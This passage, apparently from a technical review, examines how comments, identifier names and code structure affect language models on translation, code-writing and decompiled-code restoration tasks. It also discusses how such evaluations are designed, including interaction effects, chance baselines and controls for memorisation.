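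Adding comments changed success rates by about −90% to +435%, depending on the languages and models. Both extremes started from low scores. CodeLlama's successful translations from C++ to Python fell from 10 in 200 to 1, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's from Go to C rose from 20 in 200 to 107. Mistral 7B wrote the comments in both cases.

The totals also combine programs that comments helped with programs that they hurt. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 translated 250 programs from Python to Java, comments written by GPT-4o-mini fixed at least 103 translations and broke at least 8, raising the number of successful translations from 129 to 224. When CodeLlama translated the same programs from Python to Go, GPT-4o-mini's comments fixed at least 8 translations but broke at least 34, and the number of successful translations fell from 46 to 20.

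In one of the failures, accurate comments led CodeLlama to mistranslate a Java program. The program reads a height and a width, then prints rows of zeros and ones without storing them. Without comments in the Java code, CodeLlama translated it correctly into C++. GPT-4o-mini's comments repeatedly described the output as a "grid", which was accurate but suggested a design that the program didn't use. With these comments, CodeLlama created a variable called `grid` with room for 100 rows and 100 columns, and the translation failed on larger inputs.

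Gupta and colleagues also compared translations of 200 Java programs with and without their original comments, which is closer to an ordinary comment-removal test. Across the five translating models, the original comments changed the success rate by −1.7 to +4.0 percentage points. Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance with 200 programs. Comments that GPT-4o-mini wrote for the same programs raised the success rate by 1.5 to 11.0 points.

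The researchers attribute this difference to extra material in the human-written comments, which often covered warnings or inputs and averaged 19 words, compared with about 5 for the model-written ones. But the two sets also differed in how closely they followed individual lines of code, which may matter more for translation. Experiments that add model-written comments can therefore overstate the effect of deleting human-written ones.

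Docstrings written by developers had a similarly small effect in a code-writing task. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, had seven models write Python classes from outlines of real ones. Complete docstrings improved correctness by only 1 to 3%, usually too little to be statistically significant. This may be because the outlines kept their original names. One method, `get_domain_for_request`, has a docstring explaining that it returns the domain for the request.

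### Comments that contain part of the answer

In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested which properties of a comment help a model write code. They had three strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7, solve programming problems and begin each solution with a block of comments. They then placed only that block at the start of a weaker model's answer and had the weaker model write the code.

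Comments from solutions that passed the tests raised the pass@1 of four weaker models by an average of 17.2 percentage points (written as 17.2% in the paper). Comments from failed solutions did not reliably raise it. Comments written for a different problem lowered pass@1 by 20.8 points, and random text of the same length lowered it by 17.9 points.

The result for failed solutions is weak evidence by itself, because problems that defeat a strong model are hard. The weaker models solved at most about 11% of them with or without the comments, so their scores had little room to drop. Pan and colleagues therefore ran a better control, in which a model introduced one error into correct comments, such as the wrong algorithm name. Qwen3-8B scored 53.6% without comments from a strong model, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. The other three models also lost the gain and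 came within 3 points of their scores without comments.

The useful comments therefore gave the models part of a solution. About two-thirds of the gain remained when the researchers shuffled the lines, so the models seem to have used the lines mostly as separate hints. A lower score after deleting comments like these shows that the model used the hints, but not that it misread the code.

The harm from random text is also a reason not to replace deleted comments with filler to keep a program the same length. The evidence is indirect, because the random text was at the start of the model's answer and not in code it had to read.

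### Comments a model writes while coding

Deleting comments from the code a model reads is different from telling it not to write any. A model writes code in order, so a plan it writes in a comment can guide the lines that follow.

Pan and colleagues gave 14 models several instructions about commenting. When told to write no comments, Gemma-4-E4B-IT fell from 53.7% to 39.2% and GPT-5.4-Nano from 59.6% to 46.1%, but Grok-4.1-Fast barely changed, going from 85.1% to 84.8%. The models whose scores fell most usually began their answers with a block of comments, which suggests they relied on it for planning.

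Asking models for more comments did not reliably improve their scores. Of the four weaker models from the earlier experiment, only Qwen3-8B clearly improved under any of the instructions. It gained 4.4 points when told to comment heavily, about a quarter of what it gained from a strong model's correct comments. Strong models also differ greatly in how much they comment. Comments made up 0.1% of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's output and 71.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, yet both models solved about 81% of the problems.

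A test of comment removal should give the model the same instructions about its own output for both versions of the code. Asking for "code only, no comments" would handicap some models much more than others, even if the request applies to both versions.

### Wrong and outdated comments

A false comment can lower a score even when the code contains everything the model needs. Lam and colleagues inserted comments that contradicted the code and asked 17 models, all now old, to predict each program's output. In the fee function, such a comment might read "the cap has no effect." Accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.6 points when the researchers replaced names with placeholders. False messages in `print` statements lowered accuracy almost as much as false comments, so the effect wasn't specific to comments.

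Telling a model to ignore comments helped only in some cases. On one set of problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% without comments, 39.7% with false comments, and 41.8% with false comments and an instruction to ignore them. When it worked step by step, the scores were 92.1%, 70.2% and 82.1%.

A believable hint at a wrong answer could hurt performance more than a plainly false description. On the same set, such hints lowered the score of o3-mini, a reasoning model, by 28.4 points at its high reasoning setting, though it had solved every problem without them. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, lost less than one point.

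*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, October 2025) repeated the false-comment test on newer models and different problems. GPT-5's score didn't change, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 0.5% of its original value. But o4-mini lost 13.6% and Qwen3-235B lost 27.6%, although both had scored above 97% without the false comments. The average loss across 16 models was 16.0% in the results table but 20.0% in the paper's text. So a high score on clean code didn't guarantee resistance to false comments, although the best models of the time were almost unaffected on this task.

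Real documentation is usually wrong in less obvious ways. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) examines models that write tests for faulty code and can mistake the fault for correct behaviour. The researchers had models write docstrings for the code first, then checked a sample by hand. The fault misled Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24 of 48 sets of tests when the docstring repeated the fault, but in only 13 of 198 when the docstring described the correct behaviour. The docstrings may not explain the whole difference, because a hard-to-notice fault could cause both a wrong docstring and wrong tests.

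*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tests outdated text more directly, though in a project's instruction file rather than in code comments. Coding agents followed an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80. They never followed an outdated note about where some code was, because they had already found the right file. When the file contained the corrected line instead, no agent used the old command or procedure.

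The researchers also deleted the outdated line. Agents still used the old command in 1 of 80 runs and the old procedure's folder in 20 of 80, because they guessed it from the structure of the code. Tests of outdated comments also need a version with the comment deleted, because otherwise an evaluator would blame the comment for mistakes that agents sometimes make without it.

### Removing names and comments separately and together

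Names and comments often carry the same information, so the effect of removing one can depend on whether the other is still there. A test that removes only one can miss this. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), a study of agents that set up scientific software, makes the general point that changing one component at a time can't separate its own effect from its effect in combination with another.

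The remedy is to test four versions of every program. These scores are invented:

| | With comments | Without comments | Cost of losing comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| Placeholder names | 74 | 58 | 16 |

Removing comments lowers the score by 3 points when the names remain and by 16 when they don't. If the separate effects of removing comments (3 points) and names (6 points) added up, removing both would lower the score by 9 points, to 71. The actual score is 58, and this 13-point gap is called an interaction. It suggests that names and comments can partly replace each other, so the model still performs fairly well when only one is removed.

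An evaluator should report all four scores, because the loss attributed to comments depends on whether they are removed before or after the names. If the evaluator removes comments first, they seem to account for 3 points and names for 19. If the evaluator removes names first, they seem to account for 6 points and comments for 16. Neither division is more correct. The first and last scores alone would show the total loss of 22 points but not how to divide it, and an evaluator who tested only the top row might conclude that comments hardly matter.

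The same problem affects comparisons of how much names and comments matter. Trivedi and Schmitt describe a 2025 study by Simoes and Venson that varied names and comments in 12 Java classes and had nine models rate their readability. Renaming had the larger effect. It does in the invented example too, but the ratio between the two effects depends on what else has been removed. Removing names lowers the score twice as much as removing comments when the other remains (6 points against 3), but only slightly more when the other is already gone (19 against 16). The experiments above on bug fixing, translation and false comments each leave out at least one of the four versions, so they can't measure this interaction either.

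Comments often quote names, so in the version that uses placeholder names but keeps its comments, the tester should replace the quoted names with the same placeholders used in the code. Otherwise, a comment such as "multiply `days_late` by `daily_rate`" would reveal the names that the tester removed. Ordinary wording such as "the customer pays for each late day" should stay, because this version is meant to measure the value of that information.

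An interaction is also harder to measure than a single drop, because it combines the uncertainty of two differences. Suppose each drop from removing comments has a standard error of 3.3 points, as in the earlier paired example, and the two errors are independent. The standard error of the 13-point interaction is then about 4.7 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 22. A test of that size could detect a 13-point interaction but would probably miss a 5-point one.

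## Asking the model to restore names and structure

A restoration test gives a model degraded code and asks it to restore the names and structure, whereas the earlier tests asked it to do some other task with the code. The results also have a practical use, because reverse engineers, who study programs without the source code, want models to do this.

This invented C function imitates the output of a decompiler:

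```c
int FUN_00101169(long param_1, int param_2) {
    int iVar1 = 0;
    int iVar2 = 0;
LAB_00101180:
    if (param_2 <= iVar2) return iVar1;
    if (0 < *(int *)(param_1 + (long)iVar2 * 4)) iVar1 = iVar1 + 1;
    iVar2 = iVar2 + 1;
    goto LAB_00101180;
}
```

The programmer might have written this:

```c
/* Count the loans that owe a fee. */
int count_overdue(int *days_late, int num_loans) {
    int count = 0;
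    for (int i = 0; i < num_loans; i++)
        if (days_late[i] > 0) count++;
    return count;
}
```

To restore the decompiled code, a model has to propose names, such as `count` for `iVar1`, and recover types, because `param_1` looks like a plain number but is the address of a list. It also has to replace the `goto` with an ordinary loop, and it may add a comment explaining the code's purpose. In some code, the model must first identify which names were replaced. This is easy in decompiled code, where placeholders follow a fixed pattern, but harder in obfuscated Java, which mixes replaced names with real ones from outside libraries.

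Some of the original names are conventional, meaning that many programmers would choose them for a variable with that role, whatever the program is about. `i` is conventional for an index that steps through a list, and `count` for a running total. The decompiled code supports both of these names, but nothing in it supports `days_late`, so `values` would be a fair answer. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) gives a real example in which a decompiler chose `n`, a common name for a length, where the source had `ip_hdrlen`, the length of an internet packet's header. The short name isn't wrong, but it leaves out what the length belongs to.

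*DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) shows a `for` loop and a `while` loop that compile to the same instructions. The compiled program doesn't show which one the programmer wrote, so a decompiler follows convention and picks the form that readers would find most natural.

### Name recovery before large language models

Early tools used fixed rules. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes two such tools, DREAM and DREAM++, which name loop variables and the inputs of familiar library functions but do poorly on code their rules don't cover.

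DIRE replaced the rules with a neural network. To train it, Lacomis and colleagues compiled C projects from GitHub with debugging information, which preserves the original names, and decompiled them. They then removed that information, decompiled the programs again, and matched the variables in the two versions by the addresses of the instructions that use them. This produced examples with known answers from 164,632 compiled programs.

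DIRE recovered 74.3% of the original names exactly. It recovered 85.5% in functions whose whole body also appeared in the training data and 35.3% in the rest. These figures imply that more than three-quarters of the tested names came from functions in the training data. Lacomis and colleagues defend the overlap because real programs often include well-known libraries, but 35.3% is the better estimate of DIRE's accuracy on unfamiliar code. In that code, DIRE did best on conventional names. It proposed `len` for 60% of the variables that programmers had called `len`, but usually proposed `node` or `child` for `new_node`.

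DIRTY, which Chen, Lacomis and colleagues describe in *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), predicts variables' types as well as their names. On a new dataset, it recovered 66.4% of names and 75.8% of types. In *DOBF* (2021), Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues trained a model to restore obfuscated code, expecting that this would make it better at other tasks. Compared with earlier methods, the training improved translation between programming languages by up to 12.2% and code search by 5.3%.

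All these scores come from older, small, specialised models. They are a poor basis for judging current results because the programs tested and their overlap with training data differ.

### Finding the replaced names

The most detailed recent test, *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), covers both finding replaced names and proposing new ones. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues renamed the classes, methods and fields in 51 recent Java projects with three obfuscators (ProGuard, yGuard and Allatori) and decompiled the results. They then gave 175,864 methods, one at a time, to three models: Qwen3-30B-A3B with its reasoning mode off, OLMo 3.1-32B-Instruct, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, which came out in July 2026.

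The researchers tested six settings. In the first four, they gave the model the method alone, the method with an outline of its class, the method with the full class, or the full class plus any methods that directly call the method or that it calls. In the fifth, a search system added related code from elsewhere in the project. In the sixth, the model could make one or two look-ups, for example to find where a name is defined, and got back at most 700 tokens of code. The names in the extra code were also obfuscated.

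For detection, the model received a list of every identifier in the method and had to flag the replaced ones. The score is F1, which penalises both missed names and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed names)

If a method has 10 replaced names and a model flags 8 of them plus one name that wasn't replaced, F1 is 16 ÷ (16 + 1 + 2), or about 84%. Queyrut and colleagues count a name as found if the model flags at least one of its occurrences.

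Every model scored highest on look-ups. DeepSeek scored between 87.29% and 91.56%, depending on the obfuscator, and OLMo between 72.77% and 80.37%. Qwen scored between 80.85% and 87.40%, compared with below 40% in every other setting.

Showing the model more code sometimes lowered its score. DeepSeek scored between 80.69% and 85.75% with the method alone, but 16 to 20 points lower when it also saw the full class. Queyrut and colleagues suspect that irrelevant code interfered, though they didn't isolate the cause. The problem was worse for long methods. When DeepSeek also saw the class and neighbouring methods, it scored 52% on methods with eight replaced names and 19% on those with 32. A look-up returns much less code and can show directly where a name comes from. It also makes the model pick out unclear names before it answers. The researchers didn't test whether picking out those names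 would help without the returned code.

Class names were the hardest to detect. Averaged over all models, settings and obfuscators, F1 was 48.48% for classes, 61.22% for fields and 62.78% for methods. Java's syntax is a likely reason. A call such as `a()` shows that `a` is a method, and `this.a` shows that it is a field. But in `server.struct.a a = server.struct.a.getInstance()`, `a` names both a class and a local variable. Only the class should be flagged, so flagging the variable too counts as a false alarm.

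These scores cover one easy kind of renaming. The obfuscators used their default short names, often one or two letters, and the researchers left long random names and dictionary words for future work. They also excluded JADX, a tool that detects obfuscated names by length alone. Comparing the model with JADX would have shown how much of the 91.56% requires any understanding of the code.

### Scoring a proposed name

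Judging a new name is harder than judging a flag. In one example, Qwen restored a method that checks whether a file is readable. It recovered three of five names exactly and proposed sensible alternatives for the other two, `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`. The table shows how several of the study's measures would score those two suggestions.

| Measure | `getResource` for `getURL` | `logger` for `log` |
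|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Shared word parts (Jaccard) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Word parts in order (ROUGE-L) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Edit similarity | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Exact match requires the same spelling, including capitals. The next two measures split each name into word parts. `getResource` and `getURL` share one of their three distinct parts (`get`, `resource` and `url`), so the Jaccard score is 1 ÷ 3. ROUGE-L is 0.50 because half of each name's parts match. Edit similarity counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, divides by the length of the longer name, and subtracts the result from 1. For this pair, that is 1 − 6 ÷ 11. Edit similarity is the only measure in the table on which `logger` scores above zero, and that score reflects shared letters, not meaning.

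Embeddings are the lists of numbers that code-search models compare. They are meant to capture meaning, because texts that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists. BERTScore matches each token in one name to the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities, then does the same in the other direction. Suppose `get` matches `get` perfectly and `resource` has a similarity of 0.6 to `url`. The average is 0.8 in each direction, so the score is 0.8.

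However, high embedding scores can be misleading. Queyrut and colleagues also used a measure that compares names using one embedding for each whole name. DeepSeek scored at most 81.49% on it, while DOBF scored 79.23% despite recovering only 1.07% of names exactly. A tool that predicts only the verb at the start of a method's name scored 99.73%. The names `start` and `end` may also have similar embeddings because they appear in similar places, although swapping them would mislead a reader.

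Exact match has the opposite fault, since a sensible name can score zero when the programmer's choice was arbitrary or depended on facts outside the code. Lacomis and colleagues point out that `file_name`, `fname` and `filename` would all suit the same variable. In one of their examples, a variable holds memory that the operating system has just supplied. DIRE named it `buf`, short for buffer, while the programmer had named it `ret`, short for return value. DIRE's name is arguably more informative, but it scores zero.

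### How often models recovered the original names

For the naming task, Queyrut and colleagues told the models which names to replace, so detection errors didn't affect the results. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for all three obfuscators combined.

| Context | Qwen | OLMo | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method alone | 5.67 | 4.63 | 9.86 |
| Outline of the class | 7.49 | 6.32 | 13.50 |
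| Full class | 8.35 | 6.47 | 15.77 |
| Full class, callers and called methods | 8.42 | 6.46 | 16.42 |
| Search of the project | 5.79 | 5.48 | 14.31 |
| Look-ups chosen by the model | 5.90 | 5.31 | 12.09 |

The look-ups that worked best for detection did little for naming. Seeing where a name was defined may be enough to recognise that it was replaced, but choosing a good name requires knowing how the rest of the program uses the thing it names, and those clues are spread over much more code. DeepSeek used the full class and its neighbours well, while OLMo gained almost nothing beyond the outline. The neighbours could help only in some cases, because the researchers could identify neither callers nor called methods for 38% of the methods.

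The best context also depended on the kind of name. Searching the project gave DeepSeek its highest score for fields, 32.93%, compared with 24.88% from the class and its neighbours. It also raised the score for class names from 8.22% to 13.26%, but lowered the score for method names from 13.96% to 10.43%. The search index included short extracts showing where the program uses each field, which may explain the gain for fields. A method's callers, however, are good evidence of what the method is for. Queyrut and colleagues suggest class names are hard to recover because they often refer to concepts defined elsewhere in a project.

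Four older tools averaged 1.86% exact matches, but the comparison favours the language models because the older tools had to find the replaced names themselves. The researchers also had to rebuild or adapt some of the tools, and one tool predicts only verbs while another can't rename fields. On a 5% sample of the methods, Qwen and OLMo lost roughly half of their exact matches when they too had to find the replaced names. If DeepSeek also lost half, its score would fall from 16.42% to about 8.2%, still well above 1.86%.

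A model could also produce a correct name because it saw the code in training, so the researchers checked for contamination. They chose repositories created after Qwen's release and after the end of OLMo's training data, and rejected projects whose history suggested older code. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could search it directly for copies of whole files and individual methods. To exclude common code, they counted a match only if it contained at least 50 tokens and appeared in fewer than 100 documents of the main code collection. They found no copied files but some copied methods, and removed between 188 and 249 methods for each obfuscator.

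The same search was impossible for Qwen and DeepSeek, whose training data is not public. DeepSeek also came out after the repositories were created, so it may have seen some of them. It therefore had the weakest protection against contamination, and it also had the study's highest scores. OLMo, the only model with audited training data, never scored above 6.47%. DeepSeek is also newer and stronger than OLMo, so the gap between their scores isn't a measure of memorization.

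It is unclear how much names at this level help a person. Queyrut and colleagues cite an earlier user study in which restored names raised code understanding scores from 55.49% to 66.67%, but that study used functions with at least 75% of the names correct. Nearly correct names such as `getResource` may also help, but the Java study did not test them on readers.

### Restoring loops and types

Names are easier to infer when the structure around them is clear. Queyrut and colleagues added a second kind of obfuscation to 100 methods, rewriting the order of execution with extra conditions and jumps. OLMo's detection score fell from 57.86% to 46.08% and Qwen's from 38.40% to 33.89%. When they instead encrypted the text inside the program, each score fell by less than one point.

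Compilers scatter the parts of a loop in a similar way. *ALT4Decompile* (2025) attributes many decompilation errors to this, because a model has to reassemble the loop from separate blocks of instructions. Its system finds where each loop begins and ends and gives that outline to a fine-tuned model. Results on a standard benchmark improved by 22.8% for programs without nested loops and 26.4% for programs with them. A larger gain on nested loops is what one would expect if the outline helps.

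Restored code can look right and still compute the wrong thing, so evaluators also run it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *CoDe-R*, trained a small model (1.3 billion parameters) to recover a function's purpose along with its code. It was the first model of its size to exceed an average of 50% on a common benchmark for producing code that runs correctly, though almost half its results still failed.

Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared restoration systems on 45,000 compiled samples made from 500 C functions. They measured readability as the improvement over the decompiler's output, and structure as the overlap between the syntax trees of the restored and original code. The last column gives the share of samples that returned the right results in tests. Systems that work with any general-purpose model used Gemma 4 31B.

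| System | Readability gain | Structural match | Correct in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| FidelityGPT | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| SK2Decompile | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| DeGPT | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Agent4Decompile, which sends errors from the compiler and from test runs back to the model for repair, kept the program's behaviour most often but barely made the code easier to read. SK2Decompile came closest to the original structure, but only a third of its results worked. In a separate experiment with 50 functions, one round of compiler feedback raised the share of correct results by 25.5% and reduced the readability gain by 18.3%, both in relative terms. Kohli and colleagues attribute the smaller readability gain to defensive code that the model added to get the program to compile.

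Models often failed because they got types wrong. When they restored C++ functions in C++ and Rust functions in Rust, 80–88% of the results compiled but had the wrong input or output types, so the test program couldn't call them. Checking only whether the functions compiled would count all of these as successes.

### Does the program still behave the same?

Restored code can pass the supplied tests and still behave differently from the original. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) examines a function called `decode6`, which converts a position into coordinates within columns that are six units wide, except the last, which can be narrower. The original code stores the usual width and the current column's width separately, but SK2Decompile merged them into one variable. The result was tidy and passed all ten supplied tests, none of which reached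 the last column. It matched the original on only 70 of 100 newly generated inputs. The raw decompiler output was harder to read but matched on all 100.

Liu and colleagues built a general test for restored functions, using a program that searches for inputs that reach different parts of the original function. Of 12,133 restored functions that passed every supplied test, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on the generated inputs. This is a minimum, since other inputs might reveal more differences.

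The effect was larger on 291 functions from real GitHub projects. The decompiler Ghidra produced code that compiled for 75% of them and matched the original's behaviour for 74%. After the model LLM4Decompile refined that code, 90% compiled but only 62% matched. The refinement fixed 42 functions that had failed to compile or behaved incorrectly, and broke 77 that had been correct. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's test, p = 0.002).

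Many of the errors seem to come from the model filling gaps with plausible details. A decompiler might print `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, which only means "the value stored 40 bytes after this address". To write it as normal C, the model has to supply a field name and a type, and the compiled program may contain neither. Among refined and directly generated functions that compiled, 53% of those with a newly introduced field, type or called function behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the others. Most of the additions replaced something real rather than being invented outright. Models may also add more to harder functions, so the association doesn't prove that the additions caused the errors.

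Cautious editing did less harm. A version of DeGPT that used a Qwen model removed only 16% of Ghidra's placeholder vocabulary, and 69% of its functions still matched. When GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model from 2026, refined the output of another decompiler, Hex-Rays, 71% of functions matched, compared with 78% for Hex-Rays alone. Newer models can therefore lose less than LLM4Decompile did, but neither system improved the behaviour of the code it received.

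In security work, a change that seems to improve the code can be an error. Liu and colleagues also tested 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, each of which crashes on certain inputs. LLM4Decompile's versions of 25 of them no longer crashed, so an analyst reading those versions would be looking for a vulnerability that was no longer there.

Older results on JavaScript show the same conflict between clarity and correctness. Chen, Jin and Lin (2025), in *JsDeObsBench*, asked GPT-4o and five other models to reverse several kinds of obfuscation. The models simplified the code much more than two conventional tools did, but on average 37.40% of their programs failed when run, while the conventional tools' programs rarely did.

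There is much less evidence about restored comments. Kohli and colleagues found 53 different measures in 22 papers on recovering source code, but only one paper checked whether the comments were correct. In Guzmán Lorenzo's deobfuscation experiments, correct comments often appeared beside wrong names, which suggests that the two need separate checks. Wrong names remained even when they had nothing to do with the program, such as `combustion` for a repelling force.

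Readability scores alone would miss such errors. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, a model acting as a judge rated raw decompiler output 1.46 out of 5 for usefulness and refined output 4.89. The judge saw clear names and explanations, but these don't show whether a name came from the code or from the refining model's familiarity with similar programs. The paper tests this by destroying the identifiers in the decompiler's output and having the refining model process it again.

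## Checking whether restored names come from the code

A model that renames `iVar1` to `count` may have inferred from the code that the variable counts something, or it may have matched the function to one in its training data and reproduced the name. Muhammad Asjad met this problem in a pilot for *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (September 2026), where the model restored the name `n` for the input of a recursive Fibonacci function. That name is correct, but most textbooks also use it, so the model may have memorised it.

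Scores on public benchmarks can't show whether a model works out names from the code or remembers them from training. *HELIOS* (2026), for example, tests a decompilation method on compiled versions of two public problem sets, and says that models may have seen some of the problems in training. To avoid this problem, Asjad wrote new functions that no model could have seen. He also damaged the decompiler's output to test whether the names a model proposes depend on the identifiers in that output. He calls this control a "memorization floor", but acknowledges that the names a model still recovers may not come from memory.

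### Two sets of functions, three versions of each

The study uses 25 textbook functions, such as one that counts the vowels in a text, and 20 new ones. Asjad wrote the new functions after fixing his analysis plan and did not publish them until the paper came out. He also recorded digital fingerprints of the files before the run, so others can check that the functions existed by then.

The two sets are similar in difficulty. The textbook functions have 6.6 distinct identifiers on average and the new ones 6.7, and the average depth of loop nesting is the same. The new functions are shorter, at 9.1 lines against 12.4, but none of the differences he checked is statistically significant. With so few functions, he could have missed a moderate difference.

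Asjad compiled each function with and without heavy optimisation, in which the compiler rearranges code to make it run faster. He then removed the original names and decompiled the result with Ghidra. He gave Claude Sonnet 5 one function per request and asked it to propose descriptive names, restore types and add comments. He later gave the same inputs to Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Sonnet ran with reasoning turned off and Gemini with reasoning at its lowest setting, so the results don't cover models that reason at length before answering.

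The prefixes in Ghidra's names hint at a variable's type and at where the program stores it. Asjad gave the models three versions of every function:

| Version | Links between uses of a variable | Hints in the prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Kept | Kept |
| Consistently renamed | Kept | Lost |
| Scrambled | Lost | Lost |

For consistent renaming, Asjad shuffled Ghidra's own names. In the vowel counter, `param_1` became `cVar1` everywhere, which keeps the links between its uses but wrongly suggests that the parameter is a character variable. In the scrambled version, the line that controls the loop sets `local_10` to zero, then adds 1 to `FUN_00101169` and stores the result in `cVar1`. When he extended the test to all 45 functions, fewer than one link in five survived scrambling in the added samples, which is close to chance.

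The difference between the intact and renamed versions measures how much the prefixes help, and the difference between the renamed and scrambled versions measures how much the links help. The model names the same functions in every version, so these differences can't come from one version having harder functions.

### A scale from chance to a good synonym

Exact matching would miss many good names. *REBENCH* (Won et al., 2026) cites an earlier finding that two developers independently choose the same name for a function only 6.9% of the time. Asjad instead relied mainly on embedding similarity between the proposed and true names, where identical names score 1. He paired the names in the order the code declares them, so a good name in an unexpected position counts against the model. This adds noise and makes small effects harder to detect.

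Similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because even unrelated names from the study's C functions score about 0.31 on average. In *IdBench*, Wainakh, Rauf and Pradel (2019) compared several similarity measures with ratings from 500 developers and found that some matched the ratings much better than others.

To set a lower reference point, Asjad compared the names a model had proposed for one function with the true names from other functions, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average is the score expected by chance. A model that called every variable `count` would not beat this baseline, because it would score about the same on the right function as on the wrong ones. Each model needs its own baseline because models often propose compound names such as `running_total`, which tend to be less similar to real names in general than short names are.

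For the upper reference point, he wrote acceptable synonyms for the true names, such as `counter` for `count`, before looking at any model's output. These synonyms scored 0.428 on the textbook functions and 0.435 on the new ones. The second figure is less reliable because he had synonyms for only 47% of the new functions' names. The useful part of the scale, from chance to an acceptable synonym, is only about 0.2 wide.

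| Functions | Source of names | Similarity to true names | Chance | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Ghidra | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.010 |
| Textbook | Sonnet 5 | 0.367 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Textbook | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.392 | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| New | Ghidra | 0.222 | 0.212 | 0.010 |
| New | Sonnet 5 | 0.309 | 0.237 | 0.072 |
| New | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.328 | 0.223 | 0.105 |

On the new functions, Sonnet scored a little over a third of the way from chance to the synonym score, and Gemini about halfway. The models couldn't have memorised these functions, so some of the names must reflect something in the code.

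### Twelve comparisons, no clear effect

The next table shows how much similarity each model lost when Asjad removed information from all the functions in a set. A positive number means the information helped, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Information removed | Sonnet, textbook | Gemini, textbook | Sonnet, new | Gemini, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix hints | −0.005 (−0.052 to 0.039) | −0.026 (−0.085 to 0.034) | 0.019 (−0.004 to 0.042) | 0.009 (−0.033 to 0.062) |
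| Links | −0.003 (−0.064 to 0.064) | 0.015 (−0.042 to 0.079) | −0.020 (−0.049 to 0.008) | −0.002 (−0.056 to 0.051) |
| Both | −0.008 (−0.053 to 0.043) | −0.011 (−0.081 to 0.057) | −0.001 (−0.034 to 0.030) | 0.008 (−0.030 to 0.042) |

All twelve intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no effect. The paper's abstract reports that destroying the links changed the result by +0.001, with an interval from −0.026 to 0.026, but this figure doesn't appear in the full tables. For Sonnet on the new functions, the tables give −0.020, meaning the names were slightly closer to the originals after scrambling than after consistent renaming.

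The twelve comparisons provide less evidence than twelve independent ones would. The effect of removing both kinds of information is the sum of the other two effects, apart from rounding, and the two models worked on the same functions.

Asjad also calculated the smallest effect the study had an 80% chance of detecting. For the effect of removing both kinds of information, this was 0.047 for Sonnet and 0.053 for Gemini on the new functions, and 0.071 and 0.098 on the textbook ones. He claims a limit of 0.056 because a rerun had shown that the precision of a single run can be misleading.

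That limit is a little over a quarter of the useful scale, but more than three-quarters of the 0.072 by which Sonnet beat chance on the new functions. The intervals are more informative. For the effect of removing both kinds of information, Sonnet's interval ends at 0.030 and Gemini's at 0.042, each about two-fifths of what the model recovered above chance. The results therefore suggest that most of the recovery did not depend on links and prefixes, although a third of it could have depended on them.

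Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent. He recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter and testing whether the data rule out an effect that large. With 0.056 as the threshold, Sonnet's three results on the new functions would pass, since their intervals all lie within 0.056 of zero. But Asjad derived that threshold from the study's precision, not from how large a change in similarity would matter to a reverse engineer.

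### What the scrambled code still contained

Scrambling changes names and leaves everything else unchanged, including the operations, constants and loop structure. The scrambled vowel counter is still recognisable as a loop that reads characters until the end of a text. Sonnet called the function's main variable `vowelCount` when the code was intact and `vowel_count` when it was scrambled. It could have inferred the name from the constants, which include the letters the function checks for.

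Asjad also prints Sonnet's names for one of the new functions, which he picked by a fixed rule and not for its results:

| True name | Intact | Consistently renamed | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| `values` | `param_1` | `arr` | `arr` |
| `count` | `param_2` | `count` | `count` |
| `total` | `running_sum` | `running_total` | `result` |
| `index` | `index` | `i` | `i` |

Sonnet seems to have lost some information after scrambling, because `result` is less informative than `running_sum`. But Sonnet left two of Ghidra's names unchanged in the intact version and replaced them in the damaged ones. If that happened often, it would have lowered the scores on intact code and hidden a real benefit from the links. One function isn't enough to tell how often it happened.

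The names from scrambled code may also need their own chance baseline, which the paper's tables don't include. If scrambling leads a model to use short, common names such as `i` and `result`, those names may be fairly similar to the true names in almost any function. The similarity score could then stay the same even though the names carried less information about the specific function. Asjad's argument for giving each model its own baseline applies here too.

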